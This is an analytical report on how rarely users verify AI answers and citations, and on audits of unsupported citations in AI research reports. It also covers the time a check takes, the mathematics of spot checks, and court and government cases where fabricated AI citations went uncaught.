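| Checking takes too much time | 2.92 |
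| I am unsure how to check | 2.70 |

The spread of the answers suggests that many people had an opinion, even where the average was near 3. For the statement about time, the standard deviation was 1.20. It would have been 0 if everyone had chosen the middle option, and 1.41 if people had divided evenly among all five options.

About 45% of users said they were quite or extremely confident that they could evaluate an answer's accuracy, and only 4.6% were not at all confident. About 81% reported coming across false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, but they could report only the errors they noticed.

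### What links and confidence labels mean to readers

Before the survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 for an hour each. Several took the presence of links as a sign that the AI had done research. One of them did so despite having previously followed links from an AI to websites that did not exist.

Confidence ratings could also discourage checking. One interviewee assumed that a very confident AI had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". The same person said they would click on sources, but probably not when in a rush. Other interviewees disagreed about how many sources an answer needs, suggesting anything from one credible source to at least ten. The sample was eight young people, which is too few to show how common these views are.

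Warren and colleagues then tested the effect of such labels in an experiment with 5,151 chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of a conversation about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was sometimes wrong. One version gave a starting dose of 500 mg of labetalol twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshots included source icons, a confidence rating, both or neither. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated it again.

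At first, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones, giving them an average of 3.63 out of 5 compared with 3.78. Both scores fall between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate". People saw only a screenshot, so they could not open any sources. The small gap suggests that reading an answer does little to help people spot errors, even though many similar users in the survey were confident in their judgment.

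The labels also had small effects. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with source icons than with a confidence percentage, but neither differed measurably from having no label. Only about 500 people saw source icons alone and about 500 saw no label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found for references. Among people who saw a confidence rating, a high rating raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points compared with a low one. Whether the answer was right made about the same difference.

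Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer affected their trust, which makes sense because they no longer needed a hint about accuracy. In everyday use, people rarely find out whether an answer is right, so the first ratings are a better guide to how labels affect them.

### How often people say they click

Other surveys asked about clicking links after seeing an AI answer. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked American adults about AI answers to health searches in April 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey* (2025) reports a poll of 1,000 American adults for the marketing agency NP Digital.

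| Survey | Always or often | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, health searches | 65% | 24% | 8% |
| NP Digital, AI Overviews | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Reuters Institute, AI search answers | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Differences in the questions probably explain part of the spread in the results. The Annenberg question covered continuing to search by following links to websites or other resources, not just the sources cited in the AI answer. People may also look further when they are asking about their health.

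Who is counted can change a figure even more. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents across 27 countries said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to the original news sources. That is a share of all respondents, including those who do not use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the share was 42%, according to Press Gazette. The two figures are consistent, because about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is roughly 4%.

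About half (51%) of the chatbot users who clicked through said they wanted more detail, so not all of these clicks were meant as checks. But chatbot users who clicked through were more likely than people coming from search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source.

In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of people who distrusted the answers. If people clicked mainly to check answers they doubted, we would expect the reverse. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may use links to read more about a subject, or that those who click come to trust the answers because the sources match.

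Frequent users of AI search appear more likely to click its sources. Search Engine Journal's *What AI Overview Click Data Reveals About Consumer Search Behavior* reports that 50% of people who use AI search features daily click a cited source, compared with 28% of those who use them weekly or a few times a month and 14% of less frequent users. The figures come from GWI, a consumer survey firm, so they are almost certainly self-reported. The article does not give the survey question, sample size or dates.

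The marketing agency WebFX restated GWI's result as daily users clicking "50% of the time", which turns a share of people into a share of occasions. The difference matters because people who see more summaries have more chances to click at least once. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of clicking a source each time. The share of people who have clicked at least once after seeing n summaries is then

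1 − 0.99ⁿ.

By this calculation, 14% of people would have clicked at least once after 15 summaries, 28% after 33 and 50% after 69. So if GWI asked whether people ever click, its three groups could be equally likely to click on each summary and differ only in how many summaries they had seen.

### Checking AI output before using it at work

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

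The 66% includes every employee who had ever used AI results at work without fact-checking them: 42% did so at least sometimes, and 24% said they did so rarely. News coverage made this sound like a general habit. Desmarais (2025), in *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*, wrote that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work.

In the same survey, 56% said they verified the accuracy of AI output most of the time or always before using it. Since 56% and 66% add up to 122%, at least 22% of employees must have given both answers, meaning they usually check but sometimes don't. A headline that uses only one of the two questions can make these people seem more or less careful than they are.

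Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%). But they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), a category that includes breaking company rules on AI. The difference in complacent or inappropriate use remained after Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for how often people used AI.

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, people who trusted AI more scrutinized its output less at work, but in the Reuters Institute's survey, people who trusted it more clicked links more. The most likely reason is that the two surveys measured different things. Gillespie and colleagues asked about evaluating AI output and considering its limits, whereas people may click a link just to read more.

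Of the employees, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The true share may be higher, since people may be unaware of some mistakes or unwilling to admit them, even in an anonymous survey.

### Why reported checking and recorded clicks differ

Nearly all chatbot users in the survey by Warren and colleagues say they verify answers, while Pew Research Center recorded clicks on cited sources in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. Both findings can be true because the survey measured the share of people who ever verify, and Pew measured the share of visits that included a click. Someone who checks one answer a month counts as verifying sometimes, no matter how many other answers they accept without checking.

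Suppose 1,000 people each read 50 AI answers and check one. All of them can truthfully say they sometimes verify answers, even though they have checked only 2% of the 50,000 answers they read. If 5,000 of those answers are faulty and people choose which to check at random, they will check about 100 faulty ones. If they detect the fault 80% of the time, they will catch about 80 faulty answers and miss about 4,920.

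In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least one, but they checked fewer than 10% of the answers with citations.

People can also check an answer without clicking a citation. In the example, if half of the checks were separate searches or conversations with colleagues, a browsing log would show a click on a cited source for 1% of answers. One respondent to the Reuters Institute described reading an AI answer and then comparing it with another source.

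Some people never read the AI summaries in their search results. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 60% of American adults said they ever read them. If the other 40% saw summaries just as often in Pew's browsing data and never clicked the sources, the overall click rate of 1% would still be only about 1.7% among people who read them.

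Different denominators and other ways of checking can explain why people who say "sometimes" click so little, but "always or often" is harder to explain. The Reuters Institute describes its results as broadly in line with browsing records. But if a third of people make all the clicks and everyone sees the same number of summaries, a 1% overall rate means that this third clicks on about 3% of the summaries they see, which few people would call "often".

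The mismatch is smaller if respondents were also thinking of ordinary search results. Pew recorded a click on a citation or an ordinary result in about 9% of visits to pages with an AI summary. If the same third of people made all of those clicks, they would have clicked in about 27% of their visits. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 27% of searches with an overview led to an outside website, so on the same assumption that third would have gone to one in about 82% of their searches. People may therefore be fairly accurate about how often they leave the results page but inaccurate about how often they open cited sources.

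Some people probably also overstate how often they check, because checking sounds responsible. In the NP Digital poll, 13.3% said they clicked in AI Overviews "every single time." If they did, and they saw as many overviews as other people, at least 13% of overviews would lead to a click on a cited source. Pew recorded about 1%, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment found at most 2.6%. Vague wording doesn't explain the gap, since "every single time" is precise, so these people were probably exaggerating or counting clicks on other links.

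Some reported figures are consistent with browsing records. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey said they click through to links. Shi, Gu and Zhu's browsing records show that about 26% of American ChatGPT households visited an outside website from ChatGPT at least once in ten months. The match may be a coincidence, because the countries and dates differ and a household can contain several people. Both figures also count people or households rather than answers, so users could still be leaving most citations unopened.

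Surveys could better estimate the check rate, c, by asking people about the last AI answer they used and what, if anything, they did to check it. Researchers could then count individual occasions and include checks that leave no browsing record, and people would only have to remember one event instead of summarizing a habit.

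## How many faults long cited reports contain and how long checking takes

Whether a long AI report is worth checking depends on how many faulty claims it contains and how long each check takes. In audits of such reports, nearly all the links worked and most led to a page on the right topic, but the page often did not support the claim. Checking a simple fact takes a few minutes and checking a technical one sometimes takes hours, so checking a whole report can take longer than a working day.

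### Faults behind working links

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI models a web search tool and asked them to write research reports with citations. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their citations and downloaded the cited pages. The program checked whether each link opened, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The judge marked a sentence as unsupported if the page contradicted the facts, left them out or was unclear about them.

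The table gives the share of citations that failed each test for six of the eleven commercial models. The other five fall within the same ranges.

| Model | Link did not open | Page off topic | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.3% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1% | 8.9% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | 19.3% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.3% |
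| GPT-5 Mini | 0.7% | 12.6% | 61.1% |

About half of GPT-5.4's claims failed the test for support, but a reader who clicked on its citations and glanced at the pages would have found almost nothing wrong. These models are several versions old, and newer ones may do better.

Citations got worse when models did more research. Onweller and colleagues limited how many times two of the models could use web search and other tools. GPT-5.4's sources supported 78.6% of its cited claims when it was limited to 2 uses, but only 16.7% when it was allowed 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of cited pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. The exact figures are less certain than the trend, because GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, where commercial models used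 their tools 73 to 211 times, but only about 36% when limited to 70 or 100 uses.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited finished products instead of models. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to public AI research tools, some on debates such as whether to ban bottled water and some from experts in fields such as hydrology. Multiplying the average number of statements per report by the average number of citations per statement gives a rough count of citations:

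| Product | Citations per report | Citations without support | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 198 | 21% | 41 |
| YouChat deep research | 42 | 28% | 12 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 11 | 38% | 4 |
| Perplexity deep research | 6 | 42% | 3 |
| Gemini deep research | 5 | 50% | 2 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 14 | 69% | 10 |

GPT-5's deep-research tool had the lowest share of unsupported citations but by far the most of them, because its reports were so long.

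Some of these figures are doubtful. The paper's text puts Gemini's unsupported share at about 60%, not 50%. Gemini's reports also can't have cited about 28 different sources each with only five citations. Rao and colleagues counted 113 links per answer from Google's agent, so the browser scripts may have missed many of Gemini's citations.

GPT-5 Mini produced 1,272 cited statements in total, but Onweller and colleagues do not give the number of citations per report. They describe 130 research questions, yet their success rates, such as 93.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions and fit 30 exactly. With 30 reports, GPT-5 Mini would have averaged about 42 cited statements in each.

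Reports also contain claims with no citation of their own. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a report that cites a source for the efficiency of a type of solar cell. The next sentence attributes that efficiency to the way the materials are layered. It has no citation, but a reader can check it against the same source. A later claim, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, has no support anywhere in the report. An audit of only the sentences with citations would miss both claims. Han and colleagues therefore use an AI model to find the earlier sentences that an uncited claim depends on, and then test the claim against the sources those sentences cite.

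### Why the number of citations is a poor guide

Readers can't judge a report's accuracy by counting its links. Among the models that Onweller and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gave the most citations, but those citations generally had less support than Anthropic's. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, by contrast, GPT-5's deep-research tool gave the most citations and had the best support.

An answer can also cite a real, relevant article and still be wrong. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news, such as how many detainees had been moved from Syria to Iraq. Each question had five options, and the chatbots got between 69.0% and 95.6% right. Over 70% of their mistakes came from finding the wrong source or no useful source. The wrong options were plausible, so a chatbot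 that found a different article on the same subject would tend to choose one of them.

When these chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it. Research reports have high failure rates, but they combine facts from dozens of pages, while a news question requires one fact from one article. The answer options may also have raised the news scores. When Suzgun and colleagues removed them from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

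### How far the audits' AI judges agree with people

All of these fault rates depend on an AI judge. Venkit and colleagues had theirs read the full text of each source and decide whether it supported each statement. They left out the roughly 15% of pages that their software could not open. Two people made 100 of the same judgments, and the correlation between their answers and the judge's was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the people and the judge had each found support half the time, that correlation would mean they agreed on 81 of the 100.

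A judge with that many errors can make a good report look bad. Let f be the true share of faulty citations, m the share of faulty citations that the judge accepts, and a the share of sound citations that it rejects. The audit will then report a share of

f × (1 − m) + (1 − f) × a.

If the judge passes 19% of faulty citations and flags 19% of sound ones, a report with no faulty citations will appear to have 19%. The 21% for GPT-5's deep-research tool would then correspond to a true rate of only about 3%, and the 69% for GPT-5 with web search would rise to about 80%. These corrected figures are only illustrations, since some of the disagreements may be human mistakes and the judge may make one kind of error more often than the other. But the audit is much better evidence that some products were bad than of how good the best one was.

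Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they do not report how often the judge and the reviewers agreed. Two features of their method may exaggerate the faults. The judge was given only 5,000 characters of each page when judging the page's topic, and if the same limit applied when it checked whether the page supported a claim, it would have missed evidence further down. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which may have been the model's own remarks that the source was not meant to support.

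*MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026), a paper on judging the originality of research, also reports a lower fault rate for GPT-5's deep-research tool than *DeepTRACE* does. The tool's citations were accurate 87.6% of the time, so about 12% were faulty. The task was narrower than in *DeepTRACE*, and the judge compared each claim with the full text of a research paper.

People don't fully agree on whether a source supports a claim. For *Understanding before verifying* (2026), three experts in information science labeled 1,444 citations, following guidelines they had revised over several trial rounds. Their agreement was about 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the faults an audit counts are therefore borderline cases.

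Newer products still differ widely. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reports from nine systems a score out of 100 for evidence. ChatGPT's deep-research tool with GPT-6 got 86, Claude Research with Opus 5 got 70 and Gemini's tool with 3.7 Flash got 46. The score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims, so it can't be converted into a share of faulty citations. The AI evaluator agreed with people least often on evidence. In 47 of 80 pairs of reports, it matched their judgment of which report had better evidence or whether the two tied.

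The examples below use a fault rate of 10%, which is at the low end of the rates in these audits. It may be reasonable for a good current product on an ordinary subject.

### How long one check takes

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed 22 people as they checked an article about the film industry. The researchers wrote the article from data on 1,724 films and planted six claims in it, of which three were true, two were misleading and one was impossible to verify with the data. Participants had the data in a panel next to the article and could ask an AI tool for a verdict, chat with it, search the table or draw charts.

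The average session took 24.3 minutes and produced 6.0 verdicts, or about 4 minutes per verdict, including the time spent reading the article and choosing claims. The fastest participant averaged 2.4 minutes per verdict and the slowest 6.8. At 4 minutes each, checking 60 cited claims would take 4 hours, and checking all 198 citations in an average report from GPT-5's deep-research tool would take about 13 hours. By comparison, OpenAI's deep-research system took about 18 minutes to produce each report in the *MemoNoveltyAgent* tests.

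The 4 minutes may not apply well to deep-research reports. Checking a report could take longer, because the participants already had the evidence, while a report's reader has to open a different page for each claim and find the passage. The participants also had AI tools, and most were used to working with data. But thinking aloud slowed them down, and comparing groups of films in a chart can take longer than looking up a date on a web page. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent only about a minute longer on a simple factual question when they opened a source.

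Nguyen-Truong and colleagues told participants that they were studying the process, not its speed or correctness, so the times also don't measure how long an accurate check takes. Three of the 22 participants marked every claim they checked as true, with an average confidence of at least 6.6 out of 7. Half of the planted claims were misleading or unverifiable, so these three either never examined those claims or missed the problems in them.

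Technical claims take much longer to check. The most direct evidence comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), in which specialists checked 944 claims from deep-research reports on fields such as public health and control theory. The work took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per claim across all four rounds of checking. The first round took 65.5% of the time on the claims for which the paper gives a breakdown. If that share holds for the rest, a first check took about 17 minutes.

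| Time per claim | 20 claims | 60 claims | 198 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (opening a source for a simple fact) | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 3.3 hours |
| 4 minutes (film article with data supplied) | 1.3 hours | 4 hours | 13 hours |
| 17 minutes (specialist claims) | 5.7 hours | 17 hours | 56 hours |

An average claim would probably take less than 17 minutes to check, because Huang and colleagues chose important claims and ones that an AI checker had marked as doubtful. Their specialists also had to compare each claim with the wider research literature, not just the cited source. Some claims took hours because the evidence was spread over several technical papers.

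The totals in the table also assume that checkers work at the same pace and with the same care throughout. In a trial run, Huang and colleagues noticed that checkers concentrated well on the first several claims and less well after that. Even a small change of subject slowed people down. For example, someone who studied how to train language models took longer and made more mistakes on a report about how such models retrieve documents.

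### How often experts recognize a fault

The specialists in the *DeepFact* study were PhD students who had each published at least one first-author paper in the field they checked. They wrote the research questions and chose the reports they felt most confident about. Huang and colleagues told them that the claims included hidden tests and that they had to pass these to receive full pay.

The researchers tested the specialists on 143 claims with known answers. In 120 of them, the researchers had changed a real sentence to introduce an error of a kind AI models make, such as a wrong reference, a reversed cause and effect, or a finding extended beyond the group it applied to. The other 23 were correct. Without AI verdicts, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly, although they reported high confidence.

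That figure covers both recognizing correct claims and catching errors, but it still sets limits on the detection rate, d. The specialists judged 87 claims correctly. If those included all 23 correct claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 errors, or 73%. So d was between 53% and 73% for people who knew the subject, had examined every test claim and had a financial reason to be careful. The 80% used in many examples in earlier sections is generous, at least for technical claims.

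The specialists had missed planted errors that they accepted once someone pointed them out. When Huang and colleagues later revealed the test claims and explained how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the official answers.

The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds in which they could examine an AI checking agent's work. Whenever the agent disagreed with the current answer, they saw its verdict and evidence and decided which answer was better. In a breakdown that matches the results of the first of these rounds, they adopted the agent's answer in 80% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own in 83% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right.

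Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again, since no group took a second look without AI. The agents also got better from round to round. Examining a verdict was still quicker than checking a claim from scratch. In the first of the three rounds, the time per claim was a little over half that of the original check, although familiarity with the claims must have helped.

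### What a spot check can tell a reader

Few people will spend 4 hours checking a report, and peer reviewers interviewed by Fang and colleagues also said that they lacked the time to check every reference. A reader can instead check a few citations chosen at random. If a share p of the citations is faulty and the reader always recognizes a fault, k checks will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

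The formula starts with the chance that every check comes up clean. One check is clean with probability 1 − p, so k checks are all clean with probability (1 − p)^k. If the reader recognizes only a share d of the faults, p × d replaces p.

| Faulty citations | Ten checks find a fault (d = 100%) | Ten checks find a fault (d = 80%) | Checks needed for a 90% chance (d = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 15% | 114 |
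| 10% | 65% | 57% | 22 |
| 20% | 89% | 83% | 11 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 4 |

Ten checks take about 40 minutes and will nearly always find a fault in a very bad report, but they often find none in a report where a tenth of the citations are faulty. The formula assumes an unlimited number of citations, which makes little difference to the result. If 6 of a report's 60 citations are faulty, checking ten different citations has a 68% chance of finding a fault, compared with the formula's 65%.

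A reader who checks ten random citations and finds no faults can be fairly sure only that fewer than about a quarter of the report's citations are faulty, not that fewer than a tenth are. If 26% were faulty, ten random checks would still find no faults about one time in twenty.

Finding one fault warns the reader but leaves the others in place. In the report with 6 faulty citations out of 60, a reader who checks ten at random will find one of the six on average, or 0.8 if they recognize 80% of faults. Ten checks leave more faults unfound in a long report. If 41 of 198 citations are unsupported, ten checks would find at least one about 90% of the time, but only two on average. The reader then has to check many more citations, stop relying on the report, or accept that it probably contains dozens of other faults.

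The calculation also works only if the reader picks claims at random. If a reader checks only the ten most important claims, finding no faults is weaker evidence about the rest of the report.

### When a check is worth the time

Checking a claim is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the time. With p as the chance that the claim is faulty, d as the detection rate and L as the loss from acting on a faulty claim, the reader should check if

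p × d × L > cost of the time.

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, so that the check costs $4. With p = 10% and d = 80%, it pays when L is more than 4 / (0.10 × 0.80) = $50. The threshold varies a lot with the chance of a fault and the time needed:

| Chance of a fault | Time per check | Checking pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 minutes | $250 |
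| 10% | 1 minute | $12.50 |
| 10% | 4 minutes | $50 |
| 10% | 17 minutes | $212.50 |
| 20% | 4 minutes | $25 |
| 50% | 4 minutes | $10 |

By this rule, people are often right not to check. A wrong answer to most everyday questions, such as one about the plot of a film, does little or no harm. Even an important report contains many background details that would do no harm if they were wrong. Some of the researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched followed a version of the rule by postponing their checks, since L is close to zero for claims that nobody uses.

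But the rule only works if readers know roughly how large p is, and they mostly don't. The audits' estimates of p range from about 12% to over 60%, and it varies with the product, the subject and how long the agent searched. The signs that readers can easily see are misleading. If a reader assumes that 2% of claims are faulty because all the links look right, the threshold is $250. If the true rate is 20%, the threshold should be $25, and the reader will wrongly skip every claim with a possible loss between those amounts.

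A spot check can correct such a mistake, so the first few checks are worth more than the rule implies. If a report has 60 claims and each faulty one would cost the reader $100, a reader who assumes a 2% fault rate would check none of them. Ten random checks cost $40 and, if the true rate is 20%, have an 83% chance of finding at least one fault. Checking the other 50 claims would then cost $200 and prevent an expected loss of 50 × 0.20 × 0.80 × $100 = $800. If the rate really is 2%, the ten checks prevent $16 of losses on average, so the reader loses only about $24 by making them.

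Readers also tend to count only their own losses. Suppose somebody shares a report with 50 colleagues, and a faulty claim in it would cost each of them $10. None of them has reason to spend $4 on a check, since $10 is below the $50 threshold. Together they stand to lose $500, ten times the threshold, so one of them should check for the group, but each may assume that somebody else already has. The argument for not checking is strong for people who keep an answer to themselves, but much weaker for anybody who publishes a report or passes it on, because the people who bear the loss did not choose the risk.

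### Making each check cheaper

Better tools could make checking faster without requiring readers to be more diligent. If a tool cut the time per check from 4 minutes to 2, the threshold in the main example would fall from $50 to $25.

One approach is to show readers the most useful evidence first. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had AI models rank sentences of possible evidence so that a reader could stop as soon as the claim was settled. One example is the claim that the album *Telos* is by a band formed in New York City. To reject it, a reader needs two sentences, one with the band's name and one with the city where it formed, Indianapolis. Other sentences repeat the band's name, and reading them wastes time.

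The score for an ordering is

1 / (r − r* + 1),

where r is the number of sentences a reader has to get through before the claim is settled and r* is the smallest number that could settle it. If the two sentences about *Telos* are in first and third place, r is 3 and r* is 2, so the score is 0.5. A perfect ordering scores 1. The best models averaged 0.75. The possible savings are large, because in one of the three collections of claims that Alt and colleagues used, each claim came with about 42 sentences of possible evidence, of which two were enough on average.

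In a controlled user study, people given an ordered list of evidence read fewer sentences and judged claims more accurately than people given a fixed selection. Because the study compared the list with another tool, it doesn't show how much time a reader would save over opening a citation and searching the page unaided.

An AI agent can also do the first check. The agent that Huang and colleagues built reads a claim in the context of its report, searches for relevant documents and generates detailed questions about each one. Using GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of the *DeepFact* claims correctly for $1.16 per claim. A cheaper version that checked ten related claims together got 76.3% right for $0.21 per claim. A first check of 60 claims would therefore cost about $70 with the full version or $13 with the cheaper one, compared with $240 for a person who takes 4 minutes per claim at $60 an hour.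 With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, the full version got 87.2% right.

Those scores probably overstate the agent's accuracy a little, because the specialists had revised the official answers after seeing its arguments. But the agent also did well on ExpertQA, an earlier set of expert-labeled answers from other researchers. It often disagreed with the original labels, and when experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, they agreed with the agent on 28.

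The agent's results on the *DeepFact* claims imply that it caught nearly four in five unsupported claims and wrongly rejected about one in eight supported ones. A reader who checked only the claims it rejected would save most of the checking time but miss the unsupported claims it accepted.

*Ordering the evidence*, by Alt and colleagues, left out claims for which the available text contained too little evidence to decide, so its results don't cover sources that never mention the claim.

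## Documented cases in which unchecked errors were passed on

AI errors have reached courts, a government department and newspaper readers after several professionals had the chance to stop them. In most of the documented cases, someone outside the organization that released the text found the error. The most examples come from court filings, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every authority cited.

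### A nonexistent case in a decision to prosecute

In October 2026 the High Court in London decided *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, in which a boy challenged his prosecution for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service, the main prosecuting authority in England and Wales, had decided to continue the case. Her written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 ruling called *R v J*, which does not exist.

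Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the prosecutor compiled the record citing the case on April 21, and that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS sent the record to the boy's lawyers on October 7, and they discovered that the case did not exist. By October 15 the prosecutor had signed a witness statement admitting the mistake. The error therefore went unnoticed inside the CPS for more than five months, while the boy's lawyers found it within about a week. It is unclear whether the Chief Crown Prosecutor read the citation or only approved the conclusion.

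The prosecutor explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real ruling from 2009. According to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), the boy's lawyers answered that the principles she had attributed to *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either. If they were right, the correction replaced a fabricated citation with an unsupported claim. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the issue was whether the principles were wrong in law. They rejected the lawyers' criticisms and dismissed the challenge. The error created some extra work for both sides and the court but did not change the result.

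The court did not explain where the citation came from, but Bot Mutiny reports that the Guardian understands it came from an AI response during an internet search. The CPS already had a rule against this. It said that a person must always check AI output, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's story. This was the second such incident. The CPS had already admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal, though those errors came to light before the hearing.

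### How many court cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, keeps the best-known database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It had 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not try to track all fake citations in court filings.

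The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the last quarter. The latest figure may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

The kind of error may also have changed. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US federal appeals court as saying in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, in Advocate Magazine, says wholly invented cases are the easiest errors to catch with verification tools. If lawyers now remove invented cases before filing but miss false quotations, and courts miss many of those too, the count could fall by more than the number of faulty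 filings does.

Lee, a barrister who tracks British court cases involving AI hallucinations and fake citations, had counted 100 confirmed and suspected cases by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He told the Guardian that this might be a small fraction of the total, because many lower-court rulings are never published.

Errors sometimes continue even after someone finds them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer noticed that the opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The lawyer who had filed the brief replied and admitted "a serious error", but the reply cited more fictitious cases. In the end, the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations.

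Judges can also pass on errors. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* reports a Georgia divorce case in which the husband's lawyer drafted the judge's order, as is common in busy courts. The order relied on cases that AI had apparently invented, and an appeals panel later vacated it.

Much of the harm falls on people who never used the AI. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who complained that such errors waste the other side's and the court's time and money. The lawyers responsible may be fined but still win if they were right about the rest of the case.

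### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The department agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's code.

The errors came from a different use of AI. In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that its team had also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the team supplied its drafts and a full list of sources. This looks like clerical work, and a reviewer might reasonably expect it to be safer than asking AI to do the research.

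Deloitte had trained the team to compare AI output with the source material. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Deloitte (2025) accepted in a later apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte's client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also looked at the footnotes. Emails the department released show that on July 1, 2025, three days before the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in 11 footnotes. Most had a stray space in the web address. The official did not mention the invented books and articles. Those had no web addresses, so testing links could not have exposed them.

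Deloitte's report went online in July, according to Fortune (2025). Accounting Times reports that Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. On August 22, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors. The inquiry, which the department also released, listed two books whose supposed author had confirmed that neither existed, and a real article cited under the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte had cited this article to justify a principle of software design, but the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Five days later, the journalist pointed out a quotation attributed to a federal judge, supposedly from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

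The department's files also contain a check of the references, with each marked as accurate or in need of review. The notes on two footnotes say that an ombudsman's report cited as "No 3 of 2017" was really No 2, but the same wrong number is marked as accurate six footnotes later. Most of the notes concern names, dates, titles and links, so a source could pass without anyone asking whether it supported what Deloitte cited it for.

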